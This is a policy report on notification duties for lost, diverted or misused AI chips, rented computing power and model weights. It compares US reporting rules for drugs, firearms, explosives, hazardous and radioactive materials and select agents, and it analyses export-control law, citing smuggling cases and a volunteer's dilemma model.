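# Who must report lost, diverted or misused AI chips, computing power and model weights along the supply chain

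## The supply chain and the duty to notify

The most capable AI models run on specialised chips, and hardly any company designs, builds, owns and uses those chips alone. Several companies also handle the computing power that cloud providers rent out from the chips, and the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Sometimes chips, computing power or weights are lost along the way, diverted to a buyer who may not lawfully have them, or used for a purpose the supplier never agreed to. A notification duty is an obligation to tell an authority or another company, within a set time, that a defined event has happened. For chips, the authority in the United States is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

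Nobody has a reliable count of lost or diverted AI chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The figure is extrapolated from press investigations and online listings, so it is a rough estimate of the problem's size, not a count of known cases.

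### From the designer to the cloud customer

Nvidia, which has 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market by Grunewald and Fist's estimate, designs chips and leaves the manufacturing to others. It sends a design to a foundry, a factory that prints circuits onto silicon, and a packaging and testing firm then finishes the chip. The foundry does not see the chips again after they leave, but it can see who placed the order. That matters because a barred company may try to order through someone else, and BIS gave foundries and packaging firms extra checking procedures in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

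Nvidia sells its chips to server makers such as Supermicro and Dell, which build them into machines that typically hold eight. Both title and physical custody pass to the server maker. In large orders the buyer, the server maker and Nvidia often negotiate together, so Nvidia may well know the intended buyer. After delivery, Nvidia depends on inspections or software to learn where the chips go. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in December 2026 about Fleet Intelligence, which, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*, the company designed to help detect diversion.

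A server may go straight from its maker to a data centre, or pass through several layers of distributors and resellers. Ownership can change more than once while the crates sit in the same warehouse. The custodian (the party that physically holds the chips, or whose machines store the weights, whoever owns them) may be a warehouse firm that never bought the goods. Under the EAR, a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, called an in-country transfer, can need a licence as an export does, but the goods don't cross a border, so no customs officer sees them. The server maker has only a delivery address, the buyer's paperwork and whatever its auditors can inspect.

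Outsiders see even less. In October 2026 a Chinese reseller advertised 80 Nvidia servers that it said were in Malaysia and could go to Russia through Hong Kong. The analysts who found the advertisement could not confirm that any of the reseller's shipments contained restricted chips, TechRadar reported in *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (2026). Huang said chips leak out "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", The Korea Times reported in *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

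In the last physical handover, the server goes into a rack at a data centre. The data centre may own the server or only rent floor space and electricity to the company that owns it. Smugglers have used the rental arrangement. In a case that Grunewald and Fist retell from the news site The Information, a Malaysian broker helped a Chinese company order about 2,400 Nvidia chips for $120 million through a shell company. The broker also rented space in a Malaysian data centre so that any Nvidia inspectors would find the chips at the location listed in the paperwork. Some weeks later the chips went to China.

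A cloud customer can use chips from anywhere without taking title to them or custody of them. The cloud provider can see the customer's account, payments, number of chips and hours of use, but often not what the customer is computing. Companies further up the chain see none of this unless the provider tells them. *BIS Interim Final Rule* (A&O Shearman, 2026) explains that Chinese-headquartered companies have used chips they could not import by renting capacity in Southeast Asia. Under a BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026, suppliers must obtain information about a foreign data centre's know-your-customer checks, which cover who its customers are, who owns them and what they will do with the computing power.

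### From the training cluster to the outside tester

Training writes the weights to storage as large files. If the developer rents its cluster, those files are on a host's machines from the first day. A host is a cloud provider or data centre whose equipment trains, stores or runs another company's model. The developer keeps its rights in the weights, while the host has custody of them. The developer can usually read the access logs of its own account, but it can see much less of what the host's staff do or of traffic on parts of the network that only the host controls.

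To offer the model to the public, the developer copies the complete weights onto more servers, often with more than one host. Some cloud providers also sell access to the model under their own contracts, in which case the cloud provider holds the first record of who used it and for what.

Most business customers send requests to the model through an interface and get answers back, without receiving the weights. The developer can see the requests, but if the customer has built the model into a product, the developer may not know which of the customer's users typed them. Huang has the same problem with servers. A few customers receive a copy of the weights to run on their own machines, and the developer then sees only what the contract entitles it to see.

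Outside testers, whom developers engage to look for dangerous behaviour before or after release, also mostly use the model on the developer's systems, sometimes with the usual safeguards switched off. The developer logs what they do there but not what happens on the testers' own systems, where the results and login details may be kept. A tester who receives a copy of the weights becomes a custodian, like any host. These points don't apply in the same way to a developer that publishes its weights, because nobody needs to steal what anyone can download.

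### Loss, diversion and misuse

Loss means that the custodian no longer has an item, no longer has sole control of it, or cannot account for it, as when a stocktake finds 96 servers but the delivery papers list 100. Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to an unauthorised place, user or use. Fortune (2026) described a case in which US prosecutors allege that servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia were diverted to China, about half a billion dollars' worth of them in three weeks of 2025. Misuse means that someone uses an item for a forbidden purpose while it stays where it belongs. For example, a customer with a paid account at a lawful data centre might use the chips there to break into other companies' networks.

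Loss, diversion and misuse overlap. A diverted server is also lost to a warehouse owner who was not part of the scheme. But if a statute or contract requires a company to report only "loss", the company could watch a customer misuse its machines for months without having to tell anyone.

The three kinds of item also leave different traces. A missing chip leaves an empty slot, which a count will reveal unless someone has filled it with something else. According to the indictment in the Southeast Asian case, summarised in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (Nonpro Archive, 2026), the defendants set out non-working replicas so that the manufacturer's compliance staff would believe the servers were still there. Before a Commerce Department check in December 2025, they allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto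 the replicas. In an earlier count, Supermicro's compliance team had found 2,107 servers, all apparently present, according to *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026). One of the three defendants has pleaded guilty, another has pleaded not guilty and the third is at large; prosecutors have charged neither Supermicro nor Nvidia. If the allegations are true, a count is weak evidence that the servers are present unless the person counting also switches them on.

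A thief who steals model weights copies them and leaves the original in place, so the model keeps working as before and a stocktake will not reveal the theft. The developer has to detect the copying, through an access log or an unusual volume of outgoing data, or wait for the model to turn up somewhere. Police can seize a stolen server and return it, but recovering a disk of stolen weights achieves little because the thief may have kept other copies.

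Misused computing time cannot be recovered, and the misuse leaves the machines intact. The only evidence is the host's usage records, which last as long as the host keeps them. If a customer splits a job among several hosts, no single host's records show how large the job was.

The law reflects these differences only roughly. Export rules cover chips in detail and, since November 2026, rented access to them. The BIS rule that added rented access also formally removed an export control on model weights that BIS had already said it would not enforce. Some US states now impose reporting duties on frontier developers, the companies that train models above a computing threshold set in each law.

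### Four kinds of notice

"Reporting" can mean at least four different things, so a company that has done one may wrongly assume it has done another.

Most people think of a report as something a company must send to the government after something has gone wrong. For example, Grunewald and Fist describe a May 2025 bill that would require exporters to inform BIS whenever a restricted chip stopped confirming that it was outside the countries of concern. Such a duty works only if someone detects the event.

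Routine periodic reports are due whether or not anything has gone wrong. The November 2026 rule requires one, a monthly report on certain chip shipments to US-headquartered buyers in five countries (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Officials can compare these reports over time and look for chips that stop appearing in them. But if a customer has deceived the exporter, the exporter's report will show nothing wrong.

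Companies in the chain can notify each other without involving an authority. An exporter may notify a company further down the chain, for example by warning a data centre that a later change in use will need BIS approval, which is another requirement of the November rule. A host may notify a company further up, for example by telling a developer that someone has gained access to its storage. Where no law requires upward notice, only a contract can create the duty, and that duty extends past the first supplier only through a flow-down clause, which obliges a supplier to place the same duty on its own suppliers.

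A voluntary self-disclosure is a company's report to BIS that it may itself have broken the rules. Making one can reduce the penalty. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) notes that BIS has advised companies that read an existing chip control too narrowly to submit a disclosure. A supplier that discovers only its customer's wrongdoing may have no violation of its own to disclose.

### The five parts of a duty

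Any notification duty must specify who notifies, what triggers the notice, who receives it, when it is due and what it must contain. Grunewald and Fist's proposal covers all five. Anyone who initiates a transaction would have to notify BIS within a month, on a standard form, if the transaction changes the location or ownership of more than 100 controlled items and involves a foreign place or party.

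The threshold, the deadline and the required contents each leave a gap. The threshold counts computers and assemblies, so an order of exactly 100 eight-chip servers would contain 800 chips and need no notice. Grunewald and Fist observe that smugglers can combine small orders into large clusters later. In the Malaysian case the chips stayed in the data centre for some weeks, and a notice filed on the last permitted day might have reached BIS after they had gone. The monthly report under the November rule covers the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its computing power, the quantity and the date. The list in The National Law Review does not include serial numbers, though Grunewald and Fist count them among the details that would lead directly to enforcement.

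The trigger for the duty to notify is the hardest part to draft. If the reporting period starts when the event happens, a company can be in breach before it has heard of the problem. If the period starts when the company knows of the event, the drafters must specify whose knowledge counts (a night-shift technician's or only the legal department's) and how sure that person must be. The EAR's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability as well as actual knowledge, so a company cannot wait for proof. Other laws and private contracts can set a different threshold.

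### When the company that knows is not the company that must report

BIS relies largely on exporters to screen buyers, look for red flags and report violations. It had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia when Grunewald and Fist wrote. They say exporters have a limited view of their distribution networks and little reason to improve it, because criminal liability requires a wilful violation and a company that knows less runs less risk. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge but is reportedly reluctant to do so. Huang blames the complexity of the supply chain. According to Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, US officials have reportedly also found fault with Nvidia's due diligence. Both explanations could be true.

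The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, shows how little each party may know about a suspected diversion. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, according to US officials cited in IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* (2026). Huang said that Nvidia made the decision after inspections of some shipments were blocked, and that it still had no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, The Korea Times reported. On that account, a duty to report confirmed diversion would never have applied to Nvidia, whereas a duty to report refused inspections would have applied at once, because Nvidia knew about the refusals.

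Moving the duty to the custodian does not solve the problem either. The custodian knows best where the chips are, but it may also be the one smuggling them, in which case it will not report. With weights, the knowledge can be divided between two honest companies. A host may notice a large transfer out of a customer's storage without knowing what the files were, while the developer knows what they were but may not be able to see the transfer. If the law places a duty on the developer alone, the reporting deadline may not start to run until the host chooses to tell the developer about the transfer.

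## Ways of choosing which party must report

When several companies handle the same goods, a legislator can place the duty to report a loss, diversion or misuse on the sender, the custodian, the owner, the holder of a government licence, the party that first learns of it, or everyone involved. US regulators have tried each of these rules, at least in part, on older dangerous goods: controlled drugs, firearms, explosives, hazardous cargo, radioactive material, and select agents, which are germs and toxins that US law treats as a severe threat to public health. Like AI chips, these goods pass through carriers and warehouses, and the party that notices some are missing is often not the one that shipped them.

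### The sender

If opioid painkillers disappear from a carrier's van on the way from a distributor to a pharmacy, the distributor must notify the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) within one business day of discovering the loss, under a regulation in the eCFR, a continuously updated online edition of US federal rules. The carrier had the drugs, but the same regulation makes the distributor responsible for choosing a carrier with adequate security. Some pharmacies fill prescriptions centrally and send them to a retail pharmacy for collection. If one of those parcels is lost, the eCFR's *Other security controls for practitioners* requires whichever pharmacy hired the carrier to report it.

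The sender still has to report a loss that happens after a carrier takes the parcel. Under DEA guidance, collectors, which take in the public's unwanted medicines, must report any sealed bag of drugs that goes missing after a carrier picks it up, however small the amount. For losses on its own premises, a company has to report only thefts and significant losses.

For guns, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) settled who must report one that goes missing in transit with a 2016 rule, *Commerce in Firearms and Ammunition*. Under the current text, *Reporting theft or loss of firearms*, a gun that disappears from a truck or the mail counts as missing from the sender's inventory. The sender must tell ATF and the local authorities within 48 hours of discovering the loss.

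A sender knows exactly what it shipped and has the serial numbers. It is also easy to identify and can stop the next shipment. But it usually learns of a loss later than anyone else, because the buyer must first complain or the carrier must admit the loss, and a buyer who is part of a smuggling scheme won't complain. Requiring the sender to report therefore suits theft in transit much better than diversion by the customer, which is what most of the chip cases involve.

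The drug rule also limits an exporter's reporting duty to losses that occur before a customs officer releases the shipment at the port of export. If the same limit applied to chips, an exporter would not have to report a server that disappeared from a warehouse in Malaysia.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* requires the recipient to report immediately if a package has not arrived within 48 hours after the expected delivery time. An older rule for other disease agents, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2007), instead required the sender to tell the authorities after waiting five days for a notice of delivery.

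An advantage of the recipient rule is that a late package is enough to require a report, so nobody needs to decide whether a theft has taken place. The rule works because the government approves each transfer beforehand and knows who is waiting for the package. The regulation, as published on FindLaw, also requires the recipient to file a form within two business days of receiving an agent, so officials who get neither a form nor a notice of loss have a reason to contact the recipient. A dishonest recipient could still file the form and pass the goods on.

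### The custodian

If a drum of chemicals leaks on a motorway, the driver knows before the shipper does. Under the eCFR's *Immediate notice of certain hazardous materials incidents*, each person in physical possession of the material must phone the National Response Center, a federal emergency line, within 12 hours. The transport regulator, PHMSA, also requires that person to file a detailed written report within 30 days of discovering the incident.

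The custodian is at the scene, can describe what happened and can often do something about it. It also has a reason to call, because it wants help with the leak. But the listed events include deaths, injuries, evacuations, fires and spills, and not a missing package, although the custodian must also report any other situation it judges serious enough. The 12 hours start when the incident happens rather than when someone discovers it, which is fair only because a custodian can hardly overlook a fire. The same deadline could be unfair to a warehouse, which could easily overlook one missing server among hundreds.

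Custodians often know little about what they are carrying. ATF's *Reporting theft or loss of explosive materials* requires a carrier reporting stolen or lost explosives to give the brand, quantity and description, if known. A licensed dealer must also give the manufacturer's identification marks and the size, if known. A reporting duty for cloud hosts or freight companies could likewise require only the details they know.

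### The owner or the licence holder

None of the regulations assigns the duty to report based on ownership alone, but ownership does matter in practice. A task force of NABP, the association of the state boards that regulate US pharmacies, noted some confusion about which parties should report losses and to whom (*Report of the Task Force to Study Drugs Lost in Transit*, 2025). Its members agreed that a pharmacy should report if it takes ownership of a shipment and later finds drugs missing, but that the carrier should report if the pharmacy counts the drugs first and rejects the shipment.

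Most pharmacies and hospitals accept the delivery first and count later, rather than ask the courier to wait while they scan everything, so losses can go unnoticed for hours, days or weeks. An honest owner has a strong reason to look for its property eventually. With chips, however, a smuggler who buys servers through a shell company is the owner, so it has no loss to discover and won't file a report.

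Regulators of radioactive material rely on the licence holder to report loss or theft. Under the eCFR's *Reports of theft or loss of licensed material*, a licensee must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission immediately if the missing amount is at least 1,000 times a listed quantity and people outside the restricted area could be exposed. If the amount is more than ten times the listed quantity, the licensee has 30 days to report whatever is still missing by then. For shipments, the eCFR's *Reporting of events* requires the shipping licensee to report within one hour of determining that a category 1 shipment, the most dangerous kind, is missing, and within four hours for category 2.

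One option is to require the licence holder to report, since it has already told the government who and where it is and could lose its licence. The Chip Security Act, a proposed US law, would use this rule for exported chips. But the rule doesn't cover companies without a licence. Reverse distributors, which take back drugs that pharmacies can't use, show how uneven the coverage can be. According to the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP), Arkansas requires a licence for every reverse distributor that its pharmacies use, Oklahoma only for those located in the state, and North Carolina only for those that handle controlled substances. NABP's task force found that these companies often lose drugs in transit. Resellers at the far end of the chip supply chain may likewise hold no US licence.

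### The party that first knows, or everyone

One approach is to give the duty to whoever first learns of an incident, which regulators do mainly inside organisations. The DEA's position is that an employee who knows that a colleague is diverting drugs has an obligation to tell the employer's security staff. According to the eCFR, approved staff in a laboratory that holds select agents must immediately tell a designated official about a theft, a lost password or a suspicious person. *Notification of theft, loss, or release*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, then requires the organisation to notify the authorities immediately on discovery.

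Between companies, the rule is much harder to enforce. An investigator would have to establish who knew what and when, and each company could claim that another knew earlier. The rule also gives companies a reason not to look for problems. The EU's AI Act avoids part of the problem by requiring a company that uses a high-risk system to notify the system's provider first.

The rule for explosives comes closest to making everyone report. Licensees, carriers and anyone else who knows of a theft or loss from their own stock must each notify ATF and the local authorities within 24 hours of discovering it. ATF applies this to anyone who unintentionally loses possession or control of explosives, whether as owner, authorised possessor or operator, even if the loss probably happened before the shipment arrived. If a case of detonators goes missing between a factory and a quarry, both the carrier and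 the quarry may have to report it.

Duplicate reports cost money and take up officials' time. NABP's task force considered whether more reporting would overwhelm some pharmacy boards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission excuses a licensee from a second written report if another listed rule already requires one.

Some rules deliberately require two reports of the same event. When one licensee transfers certain radioactive sources to another, both must report the transfer by the close of the next business day, including the serial number if there is one. Each January, every licensee must also check its stock against the national database. If the sender's report has no matching report from the receiver, officials can see the gap even if neither company has noticed a problem. This seems to me the most useful arrangement for chip regulators to copy, because a sender's own monthly report cannot show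 whether the buyer received the goods.

The table lists the main duties to notify an authority of a loss, theft or accident. The rows on drugs, hazardous cargo and radioactive material follow the text in force in mid-2026, and the general row on select agents follows the text of May 2025.

| Goods and regulation | Who must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled drugs, suppliers (21 CFR 1301.74) | The supplier, including for losses in transit; for imports, the importer once customs has released the goods | DEA | One business day from discovery; full form within 45 calendar days |
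| Controlled drugs, pharmacies and practitioners (21 CFR 1301.76) | The pharmacy or practitioner; between a central and a retail pharmacy, whichever hired the carrier | DEA | One business day from discovery; full form within 45 days. Losses between the two pharmacies: by the same form, on discovery |
| Firearms in transit (27 CFR 478.39a) | The licensed sender | ATF and local authorities | 48 hours from the sender's discovery |
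| Explosives (27 CFR 555.30) | Licensees and permit holders, anyone else with stock, and carriers | ATF and local authorities | 24 hours from discovery |
| Hazardous materials (49 CFR 171.15) | Each person in physical possession | National Response Center | 12 hours from the incident; written report within 30 days of discovery |
| Radioactive material (10 CFR 20.2201) | The licensee | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Immediately or within 30 days, depending on quantity; written report 30 days after the call |
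| Radioactive shipments (10 CFR 37.81) | The shipping licensee | Nuclear Regulatory Commission; for category 1, also local police | One hour (category 1) or four hours (category 2) from determining the loss; written report within 30 days |
| Select agents (42 CFR 73.19) | The individual or entity that discovers the theft or loss | One of two federal agencies (CDC or APHIS), and law enforcement | Immediately; full form within seven calendar days |
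| Select agents in transit (42 CFR 73.16) | The recipient | CDC or APHIS | Immediately, once the package is 48 hours late |

Under most of these regimes, a company makes a quick call first and provides the details later. It can therefore report before it has finished investigating, and it has less excuse for waiting until it is sure.

### Why several informed parties may all stay silent

If everyone may report but nobody in particular has to, each party can hope that another will. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this problem as a game. Suppose that n companies know about a diversion. Each gains b if at least one reports it, and any company that reports pays a cost c, which is smaller than b. The gain might be a fairer market, and the cost might be legal fees or a lost customer.

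A company does best to stay silent if someone else will report, and to report if nobody else will. As *Let George Do It* explains, the game has only one equilibrium in which all the players behave alike, and in it each of them reports with a certain probability. (In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own behaviour.)

To find that probability, let q be the chance that any one company stays silent. A company that reports gets b − c for certain. A company that stays silent gets b unless the other n − 1 companies are silent too, so on average it gets b(1 − q^(n−1)). Companies will mix the two choices only if both pay the same, which means that q^(n−1) = c/b. The chance that all n stay silent is q^n, or:

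(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If reporting costs a fifth of the gain, each of two companies stays silent 20% of the time, and both do so 4% of the time. With five companies, each stays silent about 67% of the time, and all five do so about 13% of the time. As more companies are added, the chance that nobody reports rises towards 20%. With five companies, the authority also receives more than one report a little over half the time, so it doesn't save any work either.

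A penalty for silence makes reporting more likely, but its effect depends heavily on its wording. If each silent company expects a penalty worth half the cost of reporting, whatever the others do, the chance that all five stay silent falls from 13% to about 6%. If the expected penalty is as large as the cost, all of them report. But if companies are punished only when nobody reports, the half-cost penalty lowers the chance that all stay silent only to about 12%, because each can still rely on the others. A clause that excuses a company because another has already reported would therefore remove most of the penalty's effect.

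The explosives rules set separate penalties for each party that fails to report. Under ATF's *Failure to report theft or loss*, a person who knows of a loss from their stock and does not report it within 24 hours faces a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A licensee or permit holder who fails to report a theft faces up to five years in prison.

Another solution is a regulation that names one company to report. The game also has equilibria in which exactly one company reports and the rest rely on it, but without such a regulation the companies have to agree beforehand which one. As long as the named company gains more from reporting than it loses, it reports every time and the authority gets one report.

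However, the model assumes that everyone knows about the event. If the named company learns of only 80% of diversions, the other 20% go unreported, more than the 13% that go unreported with five informed companies. The named company may also want to hide the loss. NABP's task force noted that people may be reluctant to report losses for fear of disciplinary measures. If the company's own carelessness caused the loss, c may well exceed b, and the company will then stay silent unless the penalty it expects for silence exceeds c − b. Reducing the penalty for companies that come forward, as BIS does for voluntary self-disclosure, lowers c.

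The exact percentages may not hold in practice. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, ran the game once with groups of three to about 100 people, and their behaviour did not match the equilibrium. A higher cost of volunteering made people less willing to volunteer only in the smallest groups, and willingness did not consistently fall as groups grew. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) shows that a larger group can be more likely to act if the cost starts low enough and falls steeply as more people volunteer. This might apply to suppliers if a customer cannot punish all of them at once.

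Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, considered players who can see what the others do and must each decide how long to wait for someone else to act. A 24-hour deadline limits that wait, provided it applies to each company separately.

### Which rules work for model weights

Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so a trigger such as "lost", "missing" or "not received within 48 hours" may never apply. This is a serious problem for the sender and recipient rules. If someone copies the weights while a developer is sending them to a host, the complete file still arrives on time, and both companies could truthfully confirm the delivery.

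Matching reports from sender and receiver would still show which hosts hold an authorised copy of the model weights, but would not reveal unauthorised copies.

The owner rule works better for weights than for chips, because a smuggler who buys servers owns them, while a thief who copies weights does not acquire the developer's rights. The developer is still the obvious party to name, and it knows what the files are and how dangerous the model could be. It may also want to keep a theft quiet to avoid embarrassment, so it needs a penalty for not reporting as much as any other party does. The licence-holder rule is harder to apply to weights, as developers do not generally need a licence to train a model. A computing threshold that defines frontier developers can instead fix in advance who has the duty.

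The custodian rule is useful because the host may have the only record of the copying. But a developer may have placed complete copies with several hosts. If the weights turn up online and nobody can tell which copy they came from, the volunteer's dilemma returns, because each host can assume that the leak happened somewhere else and leave the reporting to the others.

The rules for select agents are the best precedent for deciding what should trigger a report about model weights. A thief can take a trace of some of these germs and grow more while the original vial stays in the freezer, much as someone can copy weights and leave the original file in place. Laboratories' internal reporting duties cover signs of access as well as missing material, including compromised passwords, altered inventory records, and the loss of a computer or drive holding information that someone could use to reach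 the agents. These duties could apply to weights with little change. The rules for radioactive shipments also cover attempted theft and suspicious activity, and drug suppliers must report orders of unusual size or frequency even if nothing is missing. An unusual volume of outgoing data could similarly trigger a report about weights, but hosts would need a threshold that routine nightly backups don't exceed.

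The remaining choice is whether notice passes from the host through the developer to the authority, or whether both companies notify the authority directly. Suppose the host has 24 hours to tell the developer, which then has 24 hours to tell the authority. The authority may hear nothing until 48 hours after the host's discovery, or nothing at all if either company stays silent. If both must notify the authority directly, the first report arrives within 24 hours of the host's discovery, but it may describe only a large transfer of unknown files. The authority would still need the developer to explain the files' contents, so the host must also notify the developer.

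## Reporting lost or diverted chips under existing export law

A US exporter that learns its chips have reached China unlawfully usually has no legal duty to tell BIS, and neither do the reseller, the freight forwarder or the foreign buyer. The EAR does require companies to correct earlier statements to BIS and to follow any reporting conditions in a licence. It also bars anyone who knows of a diversion from further handling the goods, and a company often can't comply with that ban without contacting BIS.

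### No general duty to report

BIS's *Part 764*, the enforcement part of the EAR, says that a person who learns that an export violation has occurred or may occur "may notify" the Office of Export Enforcement. The provision distinguishes this from the EAR's reporting requirements, which companies must obey or face a penalty. BIS therefore can't penalise a company merely for not reporting someone else's diversion. The only stated consequence of not reporting is that BIS may grant licences it should have refused, or that goods may leave without the licences they need.

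*Part 743* of the EAR contains the special reports that BIS requires. As of March 2026, these included a quarterly report from foundries on the advanced chips they made for certain designers. Exporters of certain powerful computers had to send BIS the serial numbers of their shipments to listed countries by the end of the following month. Employers had to report within 30 days when some foreign staff with access to quantum technology left their jobs. None of the special reports covered a chip that went missing after delivery, and neither does the monthly shipment report that BIS added in November 2026.

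### Earlier statements and licence conditions

The nearest thing to a duty to report diversion is a rule that companies keep their statements to BIS up to date. BIS treats every statement or certification a company has made to it as continuing in effect. The company must notify BIS in writing of any material change of fact or intention, immediately on receiving information that would lead a reasonably prudent person to know that the change has occurred or may occur. Licence applicants and the foreign companies that receive the goods sign certifications, and under BIS's *Part 748* those certifications become part of the EAR.

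It is unclear how far this duty extends after delivery. Suppose an exporter names a Malaysian data centre as the end user, and thieves take some of the servers six months later. On a narrow reading, the exporter need not report the theft, because its statement accurately described the shipment. On a broad reading, the exporter must write to BIS, because the stolen servers now have a different end user. The broad reading seems safer, because the rule sets no date after which a statement stops being in effect. The duty does not apply to a company that never made a statement, directly or through someone else.

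A BIS licence can also impose its own reporting duties through special conditions, as the National Law Review notes, and breaking a condition violates the EAR. The exporter is responsible for meeting the conditions unless BIS has directed one at another party. It must send each condition in writing to the party concerned and, if the licence requires it, get a written acknowledgement. BIS gives the example of a report that only the final recipient can make. A Malaysian data centre that has never dealt with BIS could therefore have a duty to report to it, and the exporter's letter would be the data centre's only notice. BIS generally keeps licences confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many chip licences have such a condition.

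### General Prohibition Ten

General Prohibition Ten, in BIS's *Part 736*, forbids anyone to deal with an item if they know that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. Being aware of a high probability of a violation counts as knowing. The ban covers selling, buying, transporting, financing, storing, using and servicing the item, and no licence exception lifts it. Someone who wilfully breaks the EAR faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

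For example, suppose a freight forwarder has 15 servers in its warehouse when the exporter emails to say that the buyer is sending them to China illegally. The forwarder may not send the servers on or keep storing them. Similarly, a server maker may not repair a machine it knows smugglers took to China, and a data centre may not run one.

The forwarder can ask BIS for permission to deal with the goods, but it must disclose what happened. Under BIS's *§ 764.5 Voluntary self-disclosure*, any person may notify the Director of Export Enforcement of a violation and request permission for activities the ban would otherwise prohibit. The signed request must describe the violation, the goods, the parties and exactly what the company wants to do. Returning the goods to the United States requires only the notification. The regulation provides no grace period while a company waits for an answer.

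A company can make such a request without admitting a violation. According to BIS's instructions page, *Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, the agency won't treat the notice as a self-disclosure if the company doesn't believe it committed a violation itself. Permission to handle the goods does not excuse any violation the company did commit.

The ban puts the most pressure on an honest custodian, which has the goods on its premises and must do something with them. An exporter whose servers have vanished is under much less pressure because it has nothing left to store or repair. It could stay silent without breaking the ban, even though it may know just as much about the diversion.

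BIS sometimes relaxes the ban for a whole group. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. BIS told genuine data centre operators that, until further notice, the guidance did not require them to stop using, storing or servicing chips that had arrived without a licence, as long as they otherwise complied with the EAR.

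### Voluntary self-disclosure

A company making a voluntary self-disclosure first sends BIS a short notice, as soon as possible after discovering the suspected violation, that describes the violation and names a contact person. If the goods can still be stopped before they reach an unauthorized recipient, the company should telephone instead and confirm in writing later. It then has 180 days to submit a full account of how and when the violation happened, with the names and addresses of everyone involved and the quantity and value of the goods. BIS recommends reviewing the previous five years of exports.

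To get credit, the company must submit its notice before the government has both learned much the same information from another source and opened an inquiry. Senior management must also have authorised the disclosure. The company gets no credit for a tip that an employee emails to BIS without permission.

Failing to disclose a significant violation is not usually a separate offence, but BIS treats a deliberate decision not to disclose as an aggravating factor when it sets the penalty. A company that stays silent and is later caught therefore loses the reduction for disclosure and may also receive a heavier penalty.

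When a company discloses a minor violation, BIS generally replies within 60 days with a warning letter or a decision to take no action. It investigates significant violations, and can still bring charges or refer the case to the Justice Department. A March 2026 Justice Department policy makes disclosure more attractive. According to Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions*, prosecutors are now expected to decline the case if a company discloses, cooperates fully and fixes the problem. Previously, the company could expect an agreement not to prosecute.

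Some evidence suggests that incentives affect how much companies disclose. BIS reported in 2024 that companies made nearly 30 percent more significant self-disclosures in the year after it announced new disclosure policies than in the year before. Industry tips that produced usable leads rose by nearly 20 percent. Comparing two years can't show that the policies caused these increases. *Exporters Under Increasing Pressure to Disclose Violations*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, cites a BIS official as saying that an earlier change, the 60-day limit for minor cases, sped up their resolution but did not change the number of disclosures. The firm also notes that a company that reports someone else's violation can earn credit in a later case of its own. This credit is the main reward for a company that reports a customer's violation but has committed none itself, and it gives little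 incentive to a company that never expects to face a case.

### Records

Even a company that doesn't have to report lost or diverted chips must keep its export records. BIS's *§ 762.6 Period of retention* sets the period at five years from the latest of several events, including the export itself and any known diversion. An exporter that ships servers in January 2027 and learns in 2030 that someone diverted them in 2029 must keep the records until 2034 instead of 2032. Once an agency has requested a record, the company may not destroy it without that agency's written consent.

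Separate census rules, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents*, require every party to the export, including carriers, agents and the foreign buyer, to keep records for five years. Investigators can use these records to reconstruct a diversion later, but the parties only have to submit them on request.

### The May 2025 guidance on warning signs

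BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists eleven warning signs and seven checks for suppliers of AI chips. Several signs concern the customer's history, such as having bought no advanced chips before October 2022, when the US controls began, or having bought far more afterwards. Others concern the chips' destination, such as a delivery to a law office, an unknown installation address, or a data centre that can't confirm it has enough power and cooling for the servers.

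The checks include finding out when the customer was incorporated and who owns it, and asking the data centre to confirm in writing that the end user may operate there. BIS also recommends visiting the site or sending an independent auditor, and advises extra scrutiny of data centres with at least 10 megawatts of capacity for such servers.

In this guidance, BIS suggested a flow-down clause requiring the customer, and its own customers, to obey the EAR, but did not ask suppliers to report diversion. The EAR has no general duty to report diversion, so the clause does not create one. A reseller could comply fully without ever telling the exporter that servers had gone missing. An exporter that wants to hear about losses needs a separate promise from the customer to report them.

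The guidance still affects reporting, because a supplier that ignored several warning signs will find it hard to deny knowledge. BIS warned companies not to "self-blind", or deliberately avoid learning the facts. Under the November 2026 rule, a supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use if a data centre won't provide information about its customers, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

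### H200-class exports to China

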